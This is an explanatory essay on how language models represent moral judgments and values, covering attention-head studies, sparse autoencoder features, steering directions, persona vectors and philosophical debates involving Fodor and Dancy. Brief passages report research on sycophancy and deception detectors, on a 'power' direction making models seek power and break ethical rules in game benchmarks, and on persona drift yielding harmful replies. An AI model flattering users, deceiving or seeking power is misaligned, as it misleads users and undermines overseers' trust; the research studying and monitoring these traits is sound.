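Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, tested whether changing the activity of a few neurons changes a model's moral judgments. They used 284 pairs of prompts, such as one about lying to save lives and one about lying to save face. For each pair, they adjusted the five neurons in each of two late layers whose activity differed most between the prompts. The answer moved in the expected direction every time, but they had chosen the direction of each adjustment by checking which way it moved that same answer. They also chose the strength of the adjustments using the pairs on which they reported results, which they acknowledge can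 inflate success. Their control prompts, about subjects such as the weather and the capital of France, required no verdict, so the study doesn't show whether the same neurons also affect judgments of bad manners.

Of the earlier studies that Liga and colleagues cite, only *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared moral content with another kind of norm.

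### Pairs judged by different standards

Liga and colleagues therefore prepared pairs of short phrases that call for many kinds of judgment. The phrases in each pair differ by one to three tokens, and one is better than the other by some standard.

| Standard | Pairs | Example (better / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | 37 | inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
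| Etiquette | 22 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Taste | 24 | trimming / hacking the hedges of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic |
| None (descriptive) | 40 | the harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

Five annotators, who did not know what the study was about, judged which version in each pair was better and rated how much the difference was a matter of each standard. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four annotators agreed with them about the better version and about whether the standard was moral, non-moral or absent. They kept 227 of the 242 rated pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms 0.2.

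The researchers gave the models each phrase followed by "is morally" and also by "is" alone. They put two sentences before both versions, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, because models rarely continue "is" alone with a word of praise or blame. They scored each phrase by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". If comforting the child scores 0.5 and mocking the child scores −0.4, the model's preference for comforting is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9. The 14 models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Half of them had been further trained to follow instructions.

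Liga and colleagues looked for the heads that matter by patching one at a time from the better version of a pair into the worse, using an older set of 73 moral pairs and 32 descriptive ones. In each model they selected the ten heads whose effect on moral pairs most exceeded their effect on descriptive pairs. This selection did not establish whether the heads were specific to moral judgment.

### Three errors that make components look moral

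The older pairs had flaws that led Liga and colleagues to identify three measurement errors, which could affect other studies too.

One way to look for heads that specialise in morality is to compare the heads' raw effects. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. But most of a model's heads are unlikely to specialise in morality. Nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs, on average 2.25 times as large. When the researchers instead compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms, using the same wording and answer words, the ratio fell to 1.03.

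They therefore switched to shares. A head's share is the size of its effect on a pair divided by the sum of the sizes of all heads' effects on that pair. Suppose the sizes of ten heads' effects add up to 0.6 on a moral pair, where the total for all heads is 3, and to 0.3 on an etiquette pair, where the total is 1.5. The ten heads' raw effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but their share is 0.2 on both.

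Another error is to word the control prompts differently from the moral ones. The older moral prompts ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically". Many more sparse autoencoder features distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones than from prompts about other norms. This was mainly because the features responded to the wording, rather than because most of them represent normative judgment in general. When the researchers put "morally" at the end of the neutral prompts, the average activation of one set of 91 features rose from 0.001 to 0.096. When they ended the moral prompts in "typically", it fell from 0.150 to 0.007.

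The remaining error is to test components on the same examples used to select them. Some heads or features will do well on any set of examples partly by luck, much as the ten best students in one exam will probably do a little worse in the next. In one early analysis, features appeared to be about 18 to 20 times as specific to morality as they would be if they were not specialized for it. Correcting for selection reduced these ratios to below 2. Liga and colleagues therefore tested their ten heads on the 227 new pairs, which they had not used to choose the heads.

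### The same heads for theft, rudeness and risk

On the new pairs, the ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect in moral judgments as in judgments by other norms. With the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio of the two shares averaged 1.00 over the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it averaged 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The researchers had decided in advance to treat ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as showing no meaningful preference for moral content. Ratios for individual models ranged from 0.70 to 1.22, but no model showed a strong preference for moral pairs.

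To check whether they had picked the wrong heads, they chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. These heads favoured moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04 when "morally" was in the prompt. Heads chosen the same way on pairs about other norms favoured those pairs by 1.01. Choosing heads specifically for moral judgment therefore made almost no difference.

When the prompt left out the word "morally", the original heads still had four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random, so they weren't merely detecting that word either. They remained about as important when the prompt was only the phrase and "is", when it asked directly whether something was good or bad, and when it ended in "socially".

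Replacing the ten heads' output with its average removed a median of 23% of the models' preference on moral pairs when the prompt included "morally", and 18% when it didn't. For the other norms, the losses were 28% and 21%. Doing the same to random sets of ten heads removed about 1% on average. In 10 of the 14 models, replacing the selected heads' output weakened moral judgments more than doing so for any of 20 random sets.

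Removing these heads shrank the difference between the models' scores for acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39% on 400 scenarios taken from the ETHICS benchmark rather than written by the researchers. The removal had much less effect on how the models ranked the scenarios. In one version of the test, a typical model scored a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one 90% of the time before the removal and 86% of the time after it.

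The heads directly contribute only about 2% of the final score, so they act mainly through later components. Many of the same neurons change their activity when an acceptable act becomes unacceptable, whether the standard is moral or not. A single direction also affects judgments of every kind. It is the average hidden state for the better versions minus the average for the worse ones. Adding it at three quarters of the model's depth made all 14 models judge moral, other normative and descriptive phrases more favourably, by 40 to 240% of their usual preference. Because the direction has this effect before the last layers and across subjects and wordings, it is much like the single total in the hundred-fact example.

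The evidence is weaker for choices than for words of praise and blame. When models had to choose between the two versions, labelled A and B, removing the ten heads reduced their preference on moral pairs by a median of 24%, compared with 5% for random heads. But removing the selected heads reduced the preference more than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models, and in two models the preference grew. The weaker evidence on choices matters for an auditor, who cares more about what a model chooses to do than about what it calls wrong.

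### Good and bad luck

In the first comparison, the ten heads' share was about a fifth larger for pairs about norms than for descriptive pairs. This could be because the heads specialise in judging conduct by a norm, or because the norm pairs were about people's actions while all the descriptive pairs were about things, such as a harvest or the taste of strawberries. To separate these explanations, Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and nobody's conduct is in question.

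Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had exactly the same share for these pairs as for pairs about norms. With it, their share was 11% larger for the pairs about norms. The heads seem to help the model judge whether something is good or bad, especially when it involves a person, even if nobody is to blame. The evidence for this is slightly weaker than for the main result, because three language models checked the new pairs instead of the annotators, and the models had been more lenient about which pairs to keep.

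The pleasantness of the words may explain part of the heads' effect, since "losing" and "mocking" both sound bad, but it does not fit every pair. "Trusting" sounds at least as pleasant as "verifying", yet trusting a surprising statistic is worse than verifying it.

### Features that respond to the word "morally"

The sparse autoencoder features gave a different result from the heads, because they respond mostly to the word at the end of the prompt. Liga and colleagues tested the features that had separated moral from neutral prompts in the older set. When the new prompts ended in "morally", these features were 70 to 99% as active for phrases about topics such as the harvest as for moral phrases. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to 1 to 33% of its previous level. Replacing "morally" with "socially" roughly halved their activity in most of the autoencoders. When "Morally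 speaking" opened the sentence instead, they were hardly more active than without any such word.

The models may still have features for moral content that the autoencoders missed. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 autoencoders captured the difference between the two versions of a pair less accurately than if they had treated the versions as identical. The researchers also chose smaller sets of features by comparing moral pairs with pairs about other norms. In most of the autoencoders, these sets did respond mainly to moral content, but removing them had almost no effect on the verdicts.

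### What is specific to moral judgment

The models can tell moral matters from other kinds. The researchers gave each model five examples, then a phrase followed by "is a matter of". Every model gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier could also identify the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy, but it did just as well on the output of ten random heads. As with any probe, its success does not show that the heads use information about the standard.

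Recognising that a question is moral has a small effect on the verdict. To test this, the researchers found, for each of the eight smallest models, the direction in the hidden states that makes words such as "ethics" more likely than words for the other standards. Removing this direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the verdicts on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models, and weakened the other verdicts less or not at all. These results held only when the prompt did not contain "morally".

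In four Llama models, removing a few hundred neurons also weakened moral verdicts by 5 to 9% and left judgments by other norms almost unchanged. However, these neurons may not be specific to moral judgment, because they apparently respond mostly to the kind of situation and only a little to who would be harmed. The researchers tested them on pairs that describe the same situation but differ in who would be harmed. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is a moral matter, whereas leaving your own undone is mainly imprudent. In the smallest Llama model, removing the neurons weakened the moral verdicts by 5.9% and the prudential ones by 5.4%. Yet the models often judged harm to others more severely than the same harm to oneself, and none of the components that the researchers examined explains more than a little of this difference.

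Other parts of moral reasoning may have more specialised pathways. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci) studies how models reason within different ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism. It reports that the pathways for these frameworks first converge and then diverge, and that blocking the unwanted branches makes a model reason within the chosen framework more often. This is compatible with a shared circuit for evaluation. A model could use the same heads under two frameworks to represent a death as bad, yet reach different verdicts on whether it is permissible to cause one death to prevent five.

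### General machinery in a stable place

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* notes that Fodor included decision-making among the central systems, and he would have expected moral judgment to share its machinery with other kinds of thinking. It does in these models, where the same attention heads help to judge theft, bad manners, clumsy gardening and bad luck. These heads matter as much for judging whether someone has checked a statistic as for judging whether someone has hurt a child, which connects moral judgment to questions of evidence, Fodor's main example of central thought. The result counts against a separate moral faculty in these models, at least among their attention heads, but has no bearing on whether people have one.

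However, the heads matter more for some tasks than for others. In one control, the models saw the same two options but were asked which contained a certain word. Removing the ten heads then did about as much damage as removing random ones, although in three models it did more damage than every random set. The heads therefore seem to be specialised, but for something much broader than morality. They have at least a fixed location and, in most of the models, a characteristic pattern of breakdown, which are two of the nine features that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for Fodor's modules.

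Fodor did not expect such general machinery to have a stable place. The same ten heads matter across subjects, across several wordings and in scenarios that the researchers did not write. Training a model to follow instructions also leaves much of the arrangement intact. In six of the seven models that Liga and colleagues compared before and after this training, the heads' shares on moral pairs correlated at 0.88 or more. At the end of the prompt, the heads draw on the words that differ between the two versions as well as on "is morally", but how much they take from each word can change with the sentence. Fixed heads with changing connections are what one would expect if Fodor was right about how widely judgment can draw on information but wrong about whether its machinery has a stable place.

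But the experiment does not show that he was right about the information, because these phrases, like most moral test cases, state nearly everything that matters. Researchers would have to test this with stories in which an unstated fact reverses the verdict, and check whether the reversal still passes through the same heads.

Fodor could point out that most of the preference survives after the ten heads are removed. But losing a fifth or a quarter of it is a large effect for ten heads, which are only 2% of the 512 in the smallest Llama model. Removing another ten, chosen for having the largest shares, eliminated a median of 41% of the preference when the prompt included "morally". The rest of the preference may come from backup components or other members of the circuit, or it may be spread thinly across the network, as Fodor would have predicted.

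The models are also small by current standards. The pattern was similar from 1 to 14 billion parameters and in all three families, which is some evidence, but not proof, that larger models share it. The researchers gave even the instruction-trained models bare text to complete, so the results do not show how a model advises a user or reasons in writing about a difficult case.

Even a complete map of this circuit would not reveal what a model values. Two models could use the same heads to turn their assessments into verdicts even if one cared far more about honesty than loyalty and the other the reverse. To find the difference, an auditor would have to examine what reaches the heads and how much weight it already has.

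## Directions for particular values and how steady their effects are

One way to examine what reaches the heads is to look for a direction for each value. If a model's hidden states had one direction for honesty and another for loyalty, an auditor could read how active each one is in a given case, push on it, and see how far the verdict moves. She would learn about the model's standing values only if the push had a fairly steady effect across cases. A push that makes the model's answers franker in business letters but more evasive about family quarrels would be a poor measure of how much weight the model gives honesty.

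### Subtracting one average from another

Researchers usually build a direction for a value from two sets of texts that differ in that value. They run the model on both sets, average the hidden states of each set at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. Details that vary within a set tend to average out, and whatever the two sets have in common cancels. The result should represent the value, but it will also include anything else that differs between the sets.

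Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, the first for how much someone suffers in a story and the second for how badly someone behaves. Two stories about cruelty give (5, 3) and (3, 5), which average (4, 4). Two stories about bad manners give (2, 3) and (0, 5), which average (1, 4). Subtracting gives

(4, 4) − (1, 4) = (3, 0)

which is a direction for suffering alone. If the researcher had compared the cruel stories with weather reports that average (0, 1), she would have got (4, 3), which mixes suffering with bad behaviour of every kind.

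She then tests the direction by steering. If a new story's hidden state is (1, 2), adding (3, 0) gives (4, 2), so the model should treat the story as involving more suffering but no worse conduct. Adding (4, 3) instead gives (5, 5), which raises both numbers. Both directions will seem to work if she asks the model only about suffering. She would have to ask about rudeness as well to discover that (4, 3) also affects those judgments. The same problem arises in real models, because the direction that Liga and colleagues found changes judgments of crimes, manners and harvests, and a careless contrast could easily pick it up.

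### Care, fairness and the other foundations

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into the foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, researchers looked for a direction for each foundation in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation and, as a contrast, about 200 in which someone merely breaks a social convention. A language model wrote most of the scenarios and human experts checked them. The convention scenarios have the same format as the moral ones and, by an automatic measure, do not sound consistently more or less negative, so comparing the two should largely cancel out general disapproval.

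The researchers first tested whether the directions could sort Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models that had not yet had instruction training, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than comparison posts did, but the overlap was large. In the model with the clearest separation, a random post about a foundation outscored a random comparison post about 66% of the time at the best layer for each foundation, when guessing would give 50%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the order was reversed at a third of the layers on average, so someone who read the care direction at the wrong layer could have concluded that a post about cruelty had nothing to do with care. Instruction training cut the share of reversed layers to 4%.

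The five directions are also not equally distinct. All 14 models barely separated loyalty from authority, so an auditor who tried to measure a model's loyalty might also be measuring its deference. In 12 of the models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory traditionally groups fairness with care.

To test whether the directions affect answers, the researchers added each one at a single layer, at up to 20% of the typical length of a hidden state, and had the models complete a questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose and fell almost linearly with the amount added. Accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested. Some foundations' scores were much easier to change than others. In the instruction-trained Llama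 3.1 8B, adding the same amount changed the score for care almost six times as much as the score for authority.

The researchers also replaced each direction with a sum of the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to it. The sum had a larger effect in 17 of the 20 cases. For care, it included separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress, so even a direction with a steady effect may combine several narrower concerns.

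The straight lines are good evidence that the directions influence what models report about their values, but weaker evidence that the influence is steady. For each foundation, the researchers picked the layer with the steepest upward response among those where the response was close to a straight line, which made a good result more likely. Each score also averages several questions, so a direction that raised most answers and lowered a few could still produce a straight line. And a questionnaire about what matters in general contains few of the circumstances that, according to Dancy, turn a reason for something into a reason against it.

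The researchers also built a direction that runs from authority to care and tested it on two other measures. On a questionnaire about broader human values, the answers moved as psychologists would predict in 76% of 84 comparisons. On a question about political views, they did so in only 4 of 14 models.

### Values that a model is told to express

A model may favour tradition without being told to, or because it has been instructed to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same directions are involved in both cases. They used the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, power, tradition and achievement. They collected 26,334 questions touching on these values from records of real conversations, and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a particular value. A language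 model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. For each condition, the researchers then subtracted the model's average activations for answers that didn't express the value from its average for answers that did, which gave an unprompted and a prompted direction for every value.

In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a value's unprompted direction raised the model's questionnaire score for that value by an average of 1.74 points on a six-point scale, and adding its prompted direction raised it by 2.21. These averages cover five languages, although the researchers built the directions from English. The directions also changed the model's behavior in a benchmark made from text adventure games. The direction for power made it seek power and break ethical rules more often, and the direction for benevolence made it do both less often.

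Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part that lay along the other. The remainder of the prompted directions still raised scores by 1.62 points, but the remainder of the unprompted ones raised them by only 0.47. Most of the influence of a model's unprompted values therefore seems to depend on something the model also uses when following instructions.

The part that the prompted and unprompted directions share appears to represent the content of the values. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones such as benevolence and achievement far apart. The shared parts of the ten directions form a similar arrangement, but the differences between the prompted and unprompted directions do not.

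Those differences point in similar directions for all ten values, and adding their average made models better at following unrelated instructions, such as marking gender in a translation. So a direction for tradition built from instructions is partly a direction for following instructions in general. This supports the suspicion that some of the value neurons Su and colleagues found help models role-play. The unprompted directions produced more varied language. When researchers steered the model towards achievement, the unprompted direction made it use more words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted one led to more words such as "achievement" and "goals".

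If values depend on one another, steering one value should also shift its neighbours in Schwartz's circle. *Steering Geometry* (2026) reports that whether this happens depends on how researchers build the steering direction. Some methods shifted related values roughly as Schwartz's theory predicts. Others changed the target value about as well but shifted related values unpredictably. Unexpected changes in other values may therefore reflect the method more than how the model's values fit together.

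### Character traits

Anthropic's persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply the same subtraction to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The process starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. The model answers questions under one prompt that encourages the trait and another that discourages it. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that clearly show or avoid the trait. They average the hidden states over each answer, then subtract the mean for answers that avoid the trait from the mean for answers that show it. Developers can use the resulting vector to suppress the trait, monitor it, or find training data that would strengthen it.

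Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four such vectors, for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour, through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers released many intermediate versions. Usable vectors first appeared after about 0.22% of the training on general text, although humour took much longer to develop than evil. Vectors from early in training still steered the finished model, even though the earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with their final versions, which is an angle of more than 70 degrees. So quite different directions can push a model towards the same trait, and finding one that works does not show that it is the trait's only location.

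A vector named after a single trait may also represent a mix of traits and styles. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares three persona vectors with features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. No single feature closely matched any of the vectors, and the highest cosine similarity was 0.38, for sycophancy. The vector for evil partly matched features for violence, manipulation and attempts to trick a model. It also partly matched a feature for elaborate, dramatic prose, as did the vector for hallucination (making things up). Pushing a model towards evil may therefore also make its writing more elaborate and dramatic.

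In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the overall structure behind such traits. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average hidden state for each. In all three models, the roles varied most along a similar direction, which ran from fantastical characters to professional ones, with the models' normal assistant character near the professional end.

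A model's position on this axis depended on the conversation. Coding and practical questions kept it near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature tended to move it away, and it then became more likely to give harmful or bizarre replies. Limiting how far the hidden states moved along the axis made such replies less common without reducing the models' abilities. The same direction thus had a useful effect in quite different conversations, even though the model's position along it kept changing. An auditor therefore could not establish how strong a trait is from a single reading, even if the direction were perfectly reliable.

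### How often steering goes the wrong way

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects, which can hide differences between examples. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each example in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, both now old models. They used 40 sets of two-choice questions, most of them about traits such as short-sightedness or willingness to accept correction. For each question, they added the direction at seven strengths, some negative, and measured how much higher the answer that showed the trait scored than the other answer. If the direction works, this difference should increase with strength. In several sets, it decreased for almost half of the questions.

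Part of the variation between questions had a trivial cause, the label on the answer showing the trait. The models were easier to steer when that label was "A" in some sets and "B" in others, even though the researchers had used both labels equally often when they built the directions. This accounted for much of the variation in some sets, but in many others most of it remained unexplained.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of the same kind in Llama 2 7B. Steering moved about a third of all examples the wrong way, with rates from 3% to 50% in individual sets. Each training example gives its own difference between two hidden states, and these differences are then averaged. Steering worked best when the differences pointed in similar directions, which gives a way to predict the sets where it will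 work poorly.

The two-number model shows why. Suppose that flattering answers differ from frank ones by (4, 1) when the subject is the user's poetry and by (−2, 1) when it is the user's politics. The average is (1, 1). Multiplying it entry by entry with each difference shows what adding it does in each case:

poetry: 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5

politics: −2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = −1

The average direction moves the model towards flattery about poetry and slightly away from it about politics. Each original direction would have worked on its own subject. Something similar may happen with real sycophancy. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that test sets for sycophancy fall into two clusters, and that detectors work well within a cluster but poorly across them. The test sets for deception did not divide as clearly. Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of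 Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), concludes more generally that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and found no relation between success and the size of the average difference between examples with and without the behaviour. Braun and colleagues measured how consistently the individual differences point in the same direction. The average difference can be large even when the individual differences vary in direction, so the two findings are compatible if consistency matters more than size.

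Some directions reverse for another reason. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of individual attention heads in three newer models, using five concepts that included short-sightedness and willingness to accept correction. They found directions that were very good at detecting a concept but consistently suppressed it when added. Similarly, the sound of an air conditioner is a good sign of hot weather, but switching it on cools the room. A head that restrains a trait might also be most active when the trait is present, although Torop and colleagues do not claim to have explained the effect. They developed a way to identify such directions without generating any text, and flipping the signs of the directions it identified improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments.

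These directions are wrong in a different way from those of Tan and colleagues. Their effect is steady across examples in general, but it is the opposite of the one expected. A reason that counts differently from case to case would produce mixed effects, so these directions do not support Dancy's view.

### How far a direction transfers

Tan and colleagues also tried their directions with new prompts, some encouraging the trait and others discouraging it. Directions that worked well with the original prompts usually worked with the new ones too, though on average less well. The correlation between a direction's effectiveness with the original prompts and with the new ones was 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Transfer tended to be worse when the model's behaviour without steering differed between the prompts. This is inconvenient because developers would often want to use a direction where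 a model does not already behave as they wish.

There is better evidence of transfer between comparisons of values. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) examines how Qwen2.5-7B trades one value off against another. The researchers derived a steering direction for one pair of values using only results from other pairs. Switching the steering from negative to positive moved the trade-off by an average of 42.8 points, as scored by a judge, compared with 59.0 for a direction fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for a random direction. If the model had learned each comparison separately, results from other pairs should have been of little use. So something general affects these trade-offs, although it may be broader than the weights of the particular values.

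Language also matters, even when the moral facts stay the same. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) reports that directions for twelve Chinese social values could distinguish choices that expressed a value from choices that expressed a competing one, scoring at least 0.75 on both of the paper's measures. But Mistral-7B's preferences on one dilemma varied across Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian. Han and colleagues took the unprompted directions and removed their overlap with the prompted ones. What remained raised questionnaire scores by 1.28 points in French but lowered them by 0.58 in Korean, although the Korean scores rose slightly when the model answered in its own words.

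### When a reversed effect would support Dancy

Suppose a model judged acts by the formula for pleasure and cruelty, in which a unit of pleasure adds 2 to the score of a harmless act and takes 4 from that of a cruel one. A researcher strengthens its direction for pleasure by one unit in 100 stories, 80 about harmless acts and 20 about cruel ones. The average effect would be

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

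She would report that the direction works on average but has the opposite effect in 20% of cases. Tan and colleagues found much the same thing. If the direction stands for a feature that is basic in Ross's sense, Dancy's view predicts this result and Ross's rules it out.

However, a reversal supports Dancy's view only if it would be less likely if he were wrong. Several of the reversals above have causes unrelated to reasons. Nobody thinks that willingness to accept correction becomes a fault because an answer is labelled B instead of A, or that benevolence becomes one because the text is in Korean instead of French. Averaging two different kinds of flattery can also produce a reversal without any single consideration changing sign.

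Researchers therefore need to compare values with concepts that are not evaluative. Steering for moral values might go wrong in a third of cases. If steering for rhyme or capital letters goes wrong just as often, the most likely cause is something about steering, and the failure rate for values is not evidence about reasons. If the rate for rhyme and capitals is only 3%, values differ in a way that needs explaining, and one possible explanation is that reasons change sign. Concepts of style work better here than factual concepts, because Dancy thinks that reasons for belief can change sign too.

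Research on non-evaluative concepts suggests that the effects of their directions are far from steady. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built directions for 36 style traits in two models. Formal tone, bullet points and capital letters were among the easiest to produce, and rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. The researchers built the directions from answers to short questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. When they used these directions on summaries and emails, many of the traits became much weaker, while the style of a tweet became stronger. The effects therefore varied in size, as Ross would allow for values, even though these traits involve no values.

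On factual and verbal tasks, directions can come closer to reversing. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes directions that researchers built by subtracting a model's hidden states for wrong answers from those for correct ones. These directions could point opposite ways depending on which answers the model already favoured in the source examples. This happened with questions about science, social bias and safety.

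*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar problem with simple word tasks. When the researchers changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new scheme, but part of the effect of steering stayed attached to the original label. In one of the two models, directions for other tasks worked at least as well as the direction for the right task, so successful steering did not show that the researchers had found the relevant direction.

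Nobody appears to have directly compared how often steering reverses for evaluative and non-evaluative concepts. Tan and colleagues and Braun and colleagues counted reversals, but mainly for character traits and attitudes. Subbiah and colleagues studied only style, and measured how strongly each trait appeared instead of counting reversals. Bas and Novak came closest, because their 50 behaviours included personality traits, misconduct such as manipulation, and formatting such as capital letters. But they reported average scores for each class, which cannot show how many individual cases reversed.

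Even on average, it is unclear which class is easier to steer. In one analysis, style and format had higher peak scores than personality and misconduct. In another, personality traits had the highest average score, 90.8 out of 100, and results for style varied widely. Steering also lowered the average coherence score from about 88 to 49, so a trait may disappear simply because the text has become incoherent.

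A fair comparison would use the same models, question format and steering strength for both kinds of concept, and would check that the text remained coherent. It would also need new directions, because most existing ones concern the model's own conduct, such as whether it flatters or deceives, while Dancy's claim is about considerations within a case, such as the pleasure an act gives someone. A researcher would have to build a direction for that pleasure, confirm that it detects pleasure equally well in harmless and cruel acts, and say in advance which verdicts steering with it should reverse. If those reversals then occurred in the stories about cruelty, regardless of language or answer order, a fault in the method would be a much less plausible explanation.

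## Does a feature labelled with a value stand for that value?

A label such as "pleasure" or "honesty" is a guess about what a feature represents, and it could be wrong even if it fits the texts that activate the feature. According to meaning holism, a view in the philosophy of language, the meaning of a word or concept depends on its relations to many others. Perhaps nobody could have the concept of honesty without the concepts of lying, belief and secrecy. If so, a feature labelled "honesty" may not represent the concept by itself.

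Meaning holism is different from isotropy, which concerns evidence. A volcano in Iceland could bear on whether Anna did wrong by staying in bed, but volcanoes aren't part of what "wrong" means. Fodor accepted isotropy but rejected meaning holism. As an atomist, he thought a word could have its meaning even if no other word meant anything. His 1983 argument therefore doesn't rely on meaning holism, and someone could reject that argument and still doubt that a feature labelled with a value stands for that value.

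### Why language models look holistic

The philosopher Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks what picture of meaning language models suggest, and leaves open whether it is true of human language. The simplest example is Word2vec, an early model trained to predict a missing word from the words around it. In training, it learned a vector for each word, typically of about 300 numbers, and words that occur in similar surroundings ended up with similar vectors. The training connects "honesty" only with other words, not with honest people. Transformers also adjust each word's vector to suit the text it appears in, but Grindrod thinks they still represent meaning by how close vectors are to one another.

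Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that two words may be near each other in one model and far apart in another, and that nothing seems to settle which model is right. Grindrod, drawing on earlier work with colleagues, replies that meaning depends on which words are neighbours. Suppose one model stores "honesty" at (4, 1), "candour" at (4, 2) and "thrift" at (0, 5), and another stores them at (−1, 4), (−2, 4) and (−5, 0). Each word has different coordinates in the two models, but in both, "candour" is 1 unit from "honesty" and "thrift" is about 5.7 units away. As far as these three words go, then, the models give "honesty" the same meaning.

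Meaning holism would not stop a researcher from locating honesty. A shop is the northernmost in town only because of where the other shops are, but it still has an address. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the neuron or direction that carries the information, from its content, which is what the information is about. Researchers often use "feature" for both. A vehicle can be in one place even if its content depends on the whole network, so meaning holism casts more doubt on the label than on the location. An auditor who had found a direction would need to examine how it relates to other directions before calling it honesty, and to check again after further training, which could change those relations without moving the direction.

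### Words as sums of features

Sparse autoencoders seem to support a different view, because they rebuild each hidden state as a sum of features. Perhaps "king" means what it does because its vector combines features such as masculine, royal and leader, and its closeness to "queen" is only a result of those features. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", a model might start with the vector for "lion", subtract ferocious and dangerous, and add cuddly and soft. Grindrod calls this the feature composition view. It would suit an auditor, who could read a model's concept of fairness as a list of features.

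One argument for the view is that features must be parts of the hidden state, since adding them together reproduces it. Grindrod answers by imagining every English word printed on its own sheet, with each sheet cut into ten strips of equal width. Many of the strips would be identical, so a shared stock of strips could rebuild many different words, but no one could learn what the words mean from the strips.

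The analogy shows that successful rebuilding is not enough. But it slightly understates the evidence for features, because people can understand many of them, and adding some of them changes what a model writes about. Anthropic researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model identified itself as the bridge. Grindrod accepts that the interpretability of features is some evidence for the view.

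Fodor defended a similar view of word meaning early in his career but spent much of the rest of it arguing against such views. He pointed out that few definitions other than those of "bachelor" and "vixen" have succeeded, and that children show little sign of learning simple meanings first and then combining them. He also drew on Quine's argument that nobody can say which truths hold by definition without arguing in a circle. Grindrod thinks features may help with some of these problems. In older theories, a simple meaning was either part of a word's meaning or not, whereas a feature can contribute by degrees. Trained models also provide new evidence about which meanings have parts.

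Another of Fodor's objections is harder to answer. If "red" means coloured plus something else, then removing "coloured" should leave a possible meaning. But whatever is left seems to apply only to red things, which are already coloured, so "coloured" added nothing to the meaning. Features also vary in strength, and it is unclear what halving the royalty in "king" would mean. Grindrod leaves this problem unsolved.

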